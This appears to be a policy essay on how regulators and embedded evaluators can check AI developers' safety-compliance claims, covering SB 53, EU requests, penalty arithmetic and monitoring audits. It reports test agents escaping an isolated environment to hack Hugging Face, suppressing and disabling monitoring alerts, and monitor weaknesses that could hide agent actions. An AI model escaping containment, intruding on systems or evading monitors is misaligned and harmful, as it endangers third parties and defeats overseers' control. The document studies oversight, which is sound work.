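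Sending the report to officials makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad finding. But the developer hires the auditor, as the control plants did in Gujarat. The law does bar specified conflicts of interest, and it requires auditors to have suitable expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Financial auditors have had decades to agree on such standards, but auditors of frontier developers would have to work out much of what "substantial" compliance means as they went along.

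Cooley warns its clients that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators by exposing gaps between written policies and actual practice, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in the audit. The advice is sensible, and it suggests that the first disputes over access will be about privilege. A developer that routed its internal reviews through lawyers might be able to withhold the clearest account of what managers thought its test logs meant.

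### California's rules for auditors and the White House accord

Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, and Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 concern the people who check AI systems, but none of them requires a developer to be audited.

As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would essentially have created a public register of AI auditors. Auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out an audit required by state law, the agency would publish their details, and anyone could report misconduct by an enrolled auditor. The PCAOB also registers auditors, but it has inspectors who re-examine their work, which the bill does not provide for. The register would also be of limited use for frontier developers as long as SB 53 does not require them to be audited.

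SB 813, as introduced, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteered. As an incentive, certification would give a developer some protection if someone sued it over an injury. Developers might welcome this, and a certifier with good engineers could learn a lot about their safety practices. But a developer might choose the body most likely to certify it and then use the certificate in court. The injured person would have to overcome evidence that came partly from the developer's own records.

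The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has even less legal force. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the agreement as nonbinding, and Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, calls it a self-regulatory framework.

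A court cannot punish a company for signing the accord and then doing nothing. But if the company tells customers that an external auditor has checked its controls, it is making a compliance claim, which the FTC or a state could treat as deceptive if no such check took place. The FTC similarly objected when Evolv called a report independent. The accord's practical effect may therefore depend on how specific the companies are in their public statements about it. A company that says only "We have an external auditor" does not disclose what the auditor examined, who chose the auditor or what level of assurance the conclusion was meant to give.

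### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first release OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without establishing that the model had reached that level.

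The Midas Project, a non-profit group that monitors AI companies, argued that under OpenAI's framework this classification also required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend, such as deceiving its users or hiding what it can do. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken the law by violating its own framework.

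OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It read the wording as requiring these safeguards only for a model with High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations, which measure related abilities instead of autonomy itself, and that internal experts had confirmed this judgment. It said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

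The Midas Project and OpenAI disagree about the criterion for a breach and about the evidence that the new model lacked autonomy. OpenAI's files can do little to resolve the first disagreement. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, the absence of the safeguards is enough to show a breach. If OpenAI's reading is correct, whether there was a breach depends on the model's autonomy, and an auditor would need the proxy evaluations and the experts' reasons. The Midas Project objected to this evidence as well, because OpenAI's previous model had already done very well on tests of autonomous work. Those results make it less plausible that the new model lacked autonomy, but they do not prove that it had the particular ability the framework meant.

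The attorney general's office told Fortune it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public ruling has settled which reading is right. If the state sued, OpenAI could probably cite the ambiguity to argue that its statements about compliance were reasonable and made in good faith. Emails from the time would then be very important evidence, as in *SuperValu*.

OpenAI's critics are right that it could have clarified the wording before the release, since SB 53 required only that it publish the change and its reasons. But a detailed framework gives outsiders more to hold against a developer than a vague framework does, and the law sets no clear minimum level of detail. *Trust but Verify* lists the detail of frameworks among the choices California still faces in carrying out the law. A rule that made developers state the trigger, the deadline and the records needed as proof for each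 commitment would have prevented most of this dispute.

### The EU's first information requests

The European Commission can check a developer's compliance without waiting for an outside group to notice a problem. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documents the Act requires providers to keep, and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate risks that might affect the whole EU.

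Under Article 101, the Commission can fine providers for intentional or negligent breaches, so it does not have to prove that a company lied. A provider that ignores a request, gives an incomplete answer or refuses access to its model faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying safety rules. EU competition law, by contrast, sets the maximum for obstruction at a tenth of the maximum for the violation.

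These powers became available on 2 August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests late that month. A lawyers' article on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so it may be the day the news spread rather than the day the office sent them.

Accounts also differ on whether companies had to reply to the August requests. They did, because the requests went to providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the Act, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and it can be fined under Article 101 for not doing so. The confusion probably comes from another type of request, which the AI Office can send about certain AI systems, such as an application that a company has built on its own model. According to Mondaq, companies need not answer a simple request of that type, although they can be fined for a misleading voluntary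 answer.

The AI Office sent two sets of requests. In one, it asked about safety and security, including how companies protect their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how companies monitor them once customers have access. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

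The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. It asked them to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission could identify likely violations without access to company records, because anyone can check whether a summary has been published. New York City's officials could not do the same for hiring algorithms because they did not know which employers were using them.

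The safety questions are harder to check. A developer can describe its monitoring accurately but leave out the week when it did not work. The Commission has the power to request that week's logs, but first needs a reason to choose that week. Companies that build products on someone else's model may provide that reason, because the Act gives them the right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. These companies are likely to notice poor documentation or a sudden change in the model's behaviour, but they will rarely know what happened while the developer was still testing it. An evaluation under Article 92 would not reveal that either.

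### The Hugging Face attack

California's lawsuit arose from events inside such a testing environment. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. According to City & State PA (2026), the models were in an isolated environment but found a way to reach the internet and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability.

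The attack lasted about two and a half days. Around 700 AI agents took part, and METR, an evaluation organisation, found the same in its own inquiry. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of them only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Hugging Face had its own records of what happened to its servers, and OpenAI could not control those records. If the agents had chosen a target with poor security logs, OpenAI and the target might both have missed the attack, and OpenAI's incident files would then have contained nothing about it.

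OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. NPR reports that the company also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

In August, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warning that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Myrow reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that fifteen states other than California have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. These demands don't give the states any documents, but they make it much harder for OpenAI to excuse deleting records later, because it could not plausibly claim that it had no reason to expect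 a lawsuit.

### California investigates and sues

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. On 30 September his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which it announced the next day in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November the state sued in San Francisco, naming the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company the foundation oversees.

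The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its title page does not list SB 53, but the ban on unlawful practices lets the state rely on breaches of other laws.

The deception charge closely resembles an audit finding. The state cites OpenAI's claims that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack. The state has to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. OpenAI may argue that words such as "robust"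 and "strict" are too vague to be false. "Constant oversight" is more specific and could be disproved using monitoring logs.

The nuisance charge could succeed even if everything OpenAI published was true. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the state's argument as weighing the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of unsafe testing.

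The state also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. OpenAI allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. NPR also reports an accusation that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

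OpenAI denies stonewalling. Myrow reports that the company says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI developer had identified.

Both accounts of the investigation could be largely accurate, because a company can hold several helpful meetings with investigators and still produce few documents. An auditor, though, would treat a briefing as an interview, which is weak evidence on its own, and a blog post as another claim by the auditee. OpenAI's best reply would be that seven weeks is a short time in which to search a large company's files, remove privileged material and protect details that could help hackers. A judge could test that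 explanation by inspecting some of the withheld material.

OpenAI had told Attorney General Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The office can now compare this number with the incidents OpenAI has described and ask about the rest.

IBTimes UK points out that the 80 incidents are ones OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, such as an agent visiting a website it was not supposed to use. One of the more serious cases in the lawsuit concerns an agent that allegedly obtained non-public data from an Australian government health website in June. OpenAI decided what counted as losing control and could count only what it noticed, so the true total could be higher. Most of the incidents may not have been reportable under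 SB 53, since the law usually requires a report only when someone has been hurt.

The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited an early October disclosure by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A gap in a factory's log usually means that a person forgot to write something down, deleted it or let a machine break. Here, the monitored agents might have created the gap without any employee knowing, a problem most auditors have never faced. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators have told Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test. An auditor would therefore have to find out whether the monitored agents could access the logs before treating the logs as complete.

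California had already sought safety commitments from OpenAI by agreement. In October 2025, Bonta agreed not to oppose a change in OpenAI's corporate structure in return for several promises. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes the agreement as binding and says it required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The committee can stop a release. This gives the state another criterion to check OpenAI against and probably another set of records, the committee's minutes. But one of the models in the July attack was not close to reaching customers at the time, and a committee that concentrates on releases can do its job properly and still miss a test that goes wrong months before release.

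As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegations. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the lawsuit could help by leading a judge to order OpenAI to improve its monitoring, and by producing a fuller account of what happened through the exchange of evidence before trial. An early settlement might prevent that fuller account from emerging. California could still secure part of it by insisting that a settlement include a public list of the incidents, with a date and a short description of each.

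### Would the penalties deter a false claim?

A dishonest developer will make a false claim if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, and will withhold its records if that costs less than producing them. To test the laws, suppose a developer has annual revenue of $30 billion, or $2.5 billion a month. A new model would raise monthly revenue by 4%, or $100 million, and half of that would be profit. By skipping a safety test and claiming to have completed it, the developer could release the model a month early and gain $50 million.

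Assume also that someone checks the claim, has a 50% chance of detecting the violation, and obtains the maximum penalty if they do. In the American states, the developer commits three violations: it breaks its framework, publishes a false model report and sends the state a false summary.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty | More than the $50 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 3 × $1 million = $3 million | $1.5 million | No |
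| New York RAISE Act | $1 million + 2 × $3 million = $7 million | $3.5 million | No |
| EU AI Act | 3% of $30 billion = $900 million | $450 million | Yes |

The New York figure assumes that a court treats the second and third violations as repeat offences, which it might not. The $50 million gain is an illustration, but the result does not depend much on it. Under these assumptions, SB 53 deters the false claim only if a month's head start is worth less than $1.5 million, which seems unlikely for a company of this size. Restoring the original $10 million maximum would raise the expected penalty to $15 million, still far below the gain.

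In Illinois, the annual audit makes it realistic to assume that someone will check. A very good auditor might find the violation every time, but that would only double the expected penalty, so the fine would still have to exceed $50 million to remove the profit.

The EU's maximum fine is high enough to deter the false claim in this example, but the Commission might not impose it. With an even chance of detection, the fine has to be above $100 million, or about a ninth of the maximum. If the Commission usually fined companies a tenth of the maximum, the expected penalty would be $45 million and the false claim would still be profitable. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, so developers have to guess how large a fine would be.

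Withholding records is a poor strategy in the EU, because the maximum fine for it is also $900 million. The fines can be much lower in California. SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to send a required document, but none specifically for resisting a broader demand for records. The attorney general can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but the fine for contempt of court in California is usually no more than $1,000. A judge can also jail someone until they obey, which would deter an executive more than either fine.

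Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. IBTimes UK reports that California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents and two defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could instead count misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting individual marketing communications as violations at $1,250 each. To reach the $100 million that would deter the developer in the example, a court would have to find 40,000 violations at $2,500 each.

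California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The amount taken would rise with the gain, but this remedy alone cannot deter a false claim, because a developer with an even chance of being caught would still expect to keep half of its $50 million gain. An injunction could cost more. If a judge's order delayed the next model by two months, the developer in the example would lose $100 million, and an even chance of that loss would cancel the whole gain.

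A developer that makes a false claim also risks its reputation, and its employees can report the claim under the whistleblower protections in SB 53. But a skipped test that causes no visible harm may never become public.

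## What outside evaluators working inside AI companies have verified

Outsiders are more likely to learn that a company skipped a test if they work inside it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let small teams of outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, work inside the companies with access to staff and internal systems. These teams have mostly studied how models behave and how well the companies monitor them. Their published work reveals much less about whether the companies did what their safety frameworks required.

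### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels, which Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, rank audits by how little they depend on the company's word.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states |
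| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing power, safety documents, past incidents, and staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3, high | Several years | The inside of every model, and any system, process or decision | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
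| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this plus the hardware, with unannounced inspections by several independently chosen teams | That nobody has found a way to cheat that the system's designers had never thought of |

A level 1 auditor might report a finding about a model, such as that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor also repeats some of the company's tests and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. One of the paper's sample conclusions for this level is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". For the AI company in the earlier example, such a finding would settle whether it tested one model in time. But the company's claim covered every new model, and a level 2 auditor cannot detect models or training runs that the company has not disclosed.

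An audit can also describe accurately what it examined and still mislead readers about the company. A developer's best-known product may be well controlled while its research models, previews for partners and internal tools are not. An audit of OpenAI's public products might have missed the danger that led to the Hugging Face attack, since one of the models involved was unreleased. Products also change after an audit, for example when an engineer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool.

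Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimated, with very high uncertainty, that a level 2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and expected it to become practical by mid-2026. They expected the top two levels to become practical in early and late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

Level 3 depends on compute accounting, which means tracking a company's use of computing power closely enough to show that no large training run is missing from its records. This is technically difficult. Auditors would also need cryptographic evidence of where logs and models came from, and secure environments in which neither side could see the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such environment, but only on small systems that customers did not use. Level 3 also faces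 organisational obstacles, because someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditors, and an oversight body would have to read their unredacted reports and be able to inspect their work.

### Who has had access

The arrangements of 2026 differ a lot in how many people they involve and what those people may see and publish.

| Evaluator and company | People and time | Subject | Main limits |
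|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | The system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents | Escorts on site, company devices that stayed there, only a broad public summary |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
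| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Early stage | Model tests, simulated attacks, and whether models behave as intended | Less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models work against their developer's controls | Selected models and data, restrictions on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | A first phase, covering one training run | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records of that run only |
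| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected tests and models, no publication about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's team at Anthropic has the broadest access. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Except on excluded subjects, staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow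 categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic reserves these terms for the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

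OpenAI agreed terms with its four evaluators in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to this committee.

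Goodfire's work looks more like consulting. It will publish some of what it learns, but the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire is independent, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to audit a company that might buy it.

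Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies the computing power, devices and workspace. METR also accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges free access and tokens (the units in which companies measure model use) from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. METR can afford to refuse fees because donors committed about $71 million in the six months before mid-August, according to its *Updates*. Refusing fees removes the incentive that made auditors lenient in Gujarat, where plants hired and paid them, but METR still needs each company's permission to return.

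Accenture has a closer commercial relationship with the company it evaluates. Anthropic says the two firms are jointly developing AI products for regulated industries, and expects their work to help large companies get more out of Claude Code, its programming tool. Accenture therefore has a business reason to want customers to trust Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate or depend on them financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets that standard depends on how much of its income comes from this partnership and how well it separates Faculty's evaluators from the people who sell Anthropic's products.

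### What the pilot at OpenAI found

The summer pilot produced the clearest evidence so far about a developer's own conduct. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, wanted to learn how much of the activity of OpenAI's internal agents the company's monitoring system covered, and whether an agent could evade it. Their two researchers could read OpenAI's code and documentation and speak to some of its technical staff.

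METR examined traffic from OpenAI's internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, and estimated that the company's monitoring system could monitor between 75% and 94% of it, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. METR also found a weakness that an agent could have used to keep hundreds of its recent actions from being monitored, and settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. These findings do not show that any agent avoided monitoring in these ways.

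Suppose agents made ten attempts to get around their safeguards, spread evenly through this traffic, and the monitors caught every attempt in the part they covered. At 94% coverage, the chance that at least one attempt went undetected would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. At 75% coverage, it would be about 94%. These figures would be too low if an agent trying to avoid detection chose the unmonitored part, as it might.

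The estimate describes the system on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system while the researchers worked. The estimate therefore does not disprove a claim about November, but it could disprove a statement that OpenAI monitored all of its internal agents in early July. An auditor checking such a statement would want the same kind of evidence.

The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators had no independent right to disclose what it redacted. So a reader of the summary cannot tell whether it omits a serious finding. METR and Redwood had agreed to these terms and said they did not intend the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent, according to UA.News' *Evaluators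 find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it had in use, but they have not checked this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a similar case. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the UK AI Security Institute was unable to verify the final version. Both fixes may work, but in audit terms each is an unsupported claim until someone independent repeats the test that the safeguards failed, which is usually much quicker than finding the original fault.

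### The Hugging Face inquiry

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came from a shorter visit. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to the text reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes METR's statement that it took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

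The investigators wanted to understand for themselves what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. Much of the evidence came from an unsanctioned message board where, METR reported, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the software grading their test worked, rather than to steal the answers.

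Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, had published its own technical timeline, so an outsider could compare it with OpenAI's account. The agents' reasoning and messages were in OpenAI's files, and no comparable outside source exists for them.

The inquiry mostly covered 7 to 13 July. It can therefore do little to confirm or refute California's allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, and it cannot establish how many other incidents there were.

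METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This assurance about the report's text is useful, but it does not cover records the investigators never saw. The three investigators had six days between them, so they would have had to rely on OpenAI's staff to find much of the relevant material and had little time to look for what was missing.

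### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, none of the four companies had redacted information important to the report's conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing confidential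 information.

Financial auditors also publish opinions without their working papers, and investors accept this, but the PCAOB can inspect those papers and punish an auditor if they don't support its opinion. No public body has a duty to re-examine METR's evidence, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too, so another team with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

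An independent expert could reduce this problem by reading the unredacted report under a confidentiality agreement and publishing a short opinion on whether the evidence supports it. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce includes part of this, since the board's safety committee will get the full findings, but that committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

### Using what employees say

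Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or undermine the people in charge of them, agreed not to publish information from interviews with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes these terms from Apollo's announcement.

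Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitoring system was off for a weekend in May. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs and publish it without OpenAI's attestation. If the logs for that weekend no longer exist, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI can sign a statement or refuse, and if it refuses, Apollo has to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

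Financial auditors also distrust interviews, so they too would look for the logs. They also collect written representations, which are formal statements of fact by managers. A signed statement has some advantages over an informal remark, because it makes the company check the facts and gives a regulator something definite to hold against the company if they are false. The rule also protects OpenAI if an engineer misremembers what happened that weekend.

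If the company refuses to attest to a statement, an auditor working under ISAE 3000 would have to qualify or withhold its conclusion. Apollo can also explain how the refusal limited its work, but it may have to leave the engineer's account unpublished. OpenAI has a strong incentive to attest quickly to favourable statements and slowly to damaging ones, so each published interview could be accurate while the interviews as a whole give a biased picture.

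Asking for an attestation may also reveal who spoke. If only two engineers knew about that weekend, OpenAI could easily guess which of them told Apollo. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Those interviews would help only if evaluators could use the answers without sending them to the company.

Brundage and colleagues propose a stricter response to missing evidence, in which auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disagreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of the agreement. If the explanation is specific enough, readers can draw their own inferences. "OpenAI declined to attest to one statement about monitoring in May" would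 be much more useful than a general warning that some information was unavailable.

### Security, secrets and users' data

The companies have reasonable grounds for some of these limits. Anthropic argues that some of its safety work could help malicious people, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. It also argues that giving outsiders deep access is an alternative to publishing everything. Customers have not agreed to let METR read their conversations. Companies would find it hard to preserve legal privilege if they shared their lawyers' advice with an outside organisation.

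Evaluators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems systematically. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a small non-profit might well be an easier target than an AI company for someone trying to steal the company's secrets. Keeping the evaluators' devices on the premises, as OpenAI did in the pilot, deals with this risk without hiding anything from the evaluators.

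Trade secrets are harder to handle. Reuters reported that the companies feared evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. But that information can be essential to judging a risk, because the method that makes a model more capable may also make it more dangerous. METR's access at Anthropic excluded model architecture. That probably matters little to an auditor checking whether a test finished before a release, but it could matter a lot to someone assessing whether the test was good enough.

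A company can sometimes share evidence with an evaluator even when it has a reason to keep that evidence from the public. Transluce, for example, will study at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models, though it is banned from publishing results about them and can report only in private. Those models were the ones at issue in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, when at least one of them had no customers who could have complained about it.

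### Small teams and a broader promise

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected to the size of METR's team at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work permanently inside the largest banks. Krell said that banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures established over decades. He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. In the same article, John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

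Krell is right about an audit of the whole company, but six people could thoroughly check a narrow claim, such as whether nine named models passed their tests before release. The team's size is a good reason for it to choose a few precise claims and publish which ones it left out.

A second complaint is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR has criticised both companies, so choosing it has not guaranteed either one a favourable report. The greater risk is that a company will gradually give more access to evaluators who criticise it less, which nobody could detect from a single report.

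Critics also argue that OpenAI has not kept a promise. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, after Anthropic made the same commitment. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain people. Nathan Calvin, another critic, called METR's assignment extremely narrow, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assignment was less expansive than METR had proposed.

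OpenAI presented the November agreements as carrying out the White House accord, not Altman's pledge. It called them a first phase and said their protocols balance deep access against security and confidentiality in a field that has no standard terms yet. Mowshowitz and Calvin think the work is worth doing. Altman's pledge is itself a compliance claim. By Transluce's description, OpenAI had not fulfilled it by mid-November, although Altman had not promised to do so by then.

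The dispute became more bitter in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. A company that opens its systems to outsiders needs rules about what staff may tell them, and enforcing those rules is not in itself retaliation.

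The three researchers argue that the November terms are a retreat from Altman's pledge and make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these conversations were happening at all when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

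These accounts do not directly contradict each other, because the researchers could have broken OpenAI's rules and the rules could still be too restrictive for a serious evaluation. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR or Apollo. That could make the evaluators' work much harder, because an employee who volunteers information is one of the few people who can tell them about a record they did not know to ask for.

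### Which arrangements test a compliance claim

Companies have mostly used outside assessors to learn about models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add evidence to claims about safety capabilities and protections. Goodfire's work and METR's study of OpenAI's large training run fit this description. Such assessments may reveal a dangerous tendency in a model, but they will not show whether managers followed the release procedure.

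Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The third claim is about events during a period, while the others are about what a model is like or how easily someone could catch it. The third therefore has the same completeness problem as a claim to have reported every incident. Apollo will get monitoring records and flagged behaviour, but it will also need to know how much traffic the monitors did not cover.

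The summer pilot tested whether one of OpenAI's controls worked, which is part of a compliance audit, but it did not compare the result with a particular commitment in OpenAI's safety framework. METR's mandate at Anthropic is broad enough for such a comparison because it covers the company's practices as well as its models.

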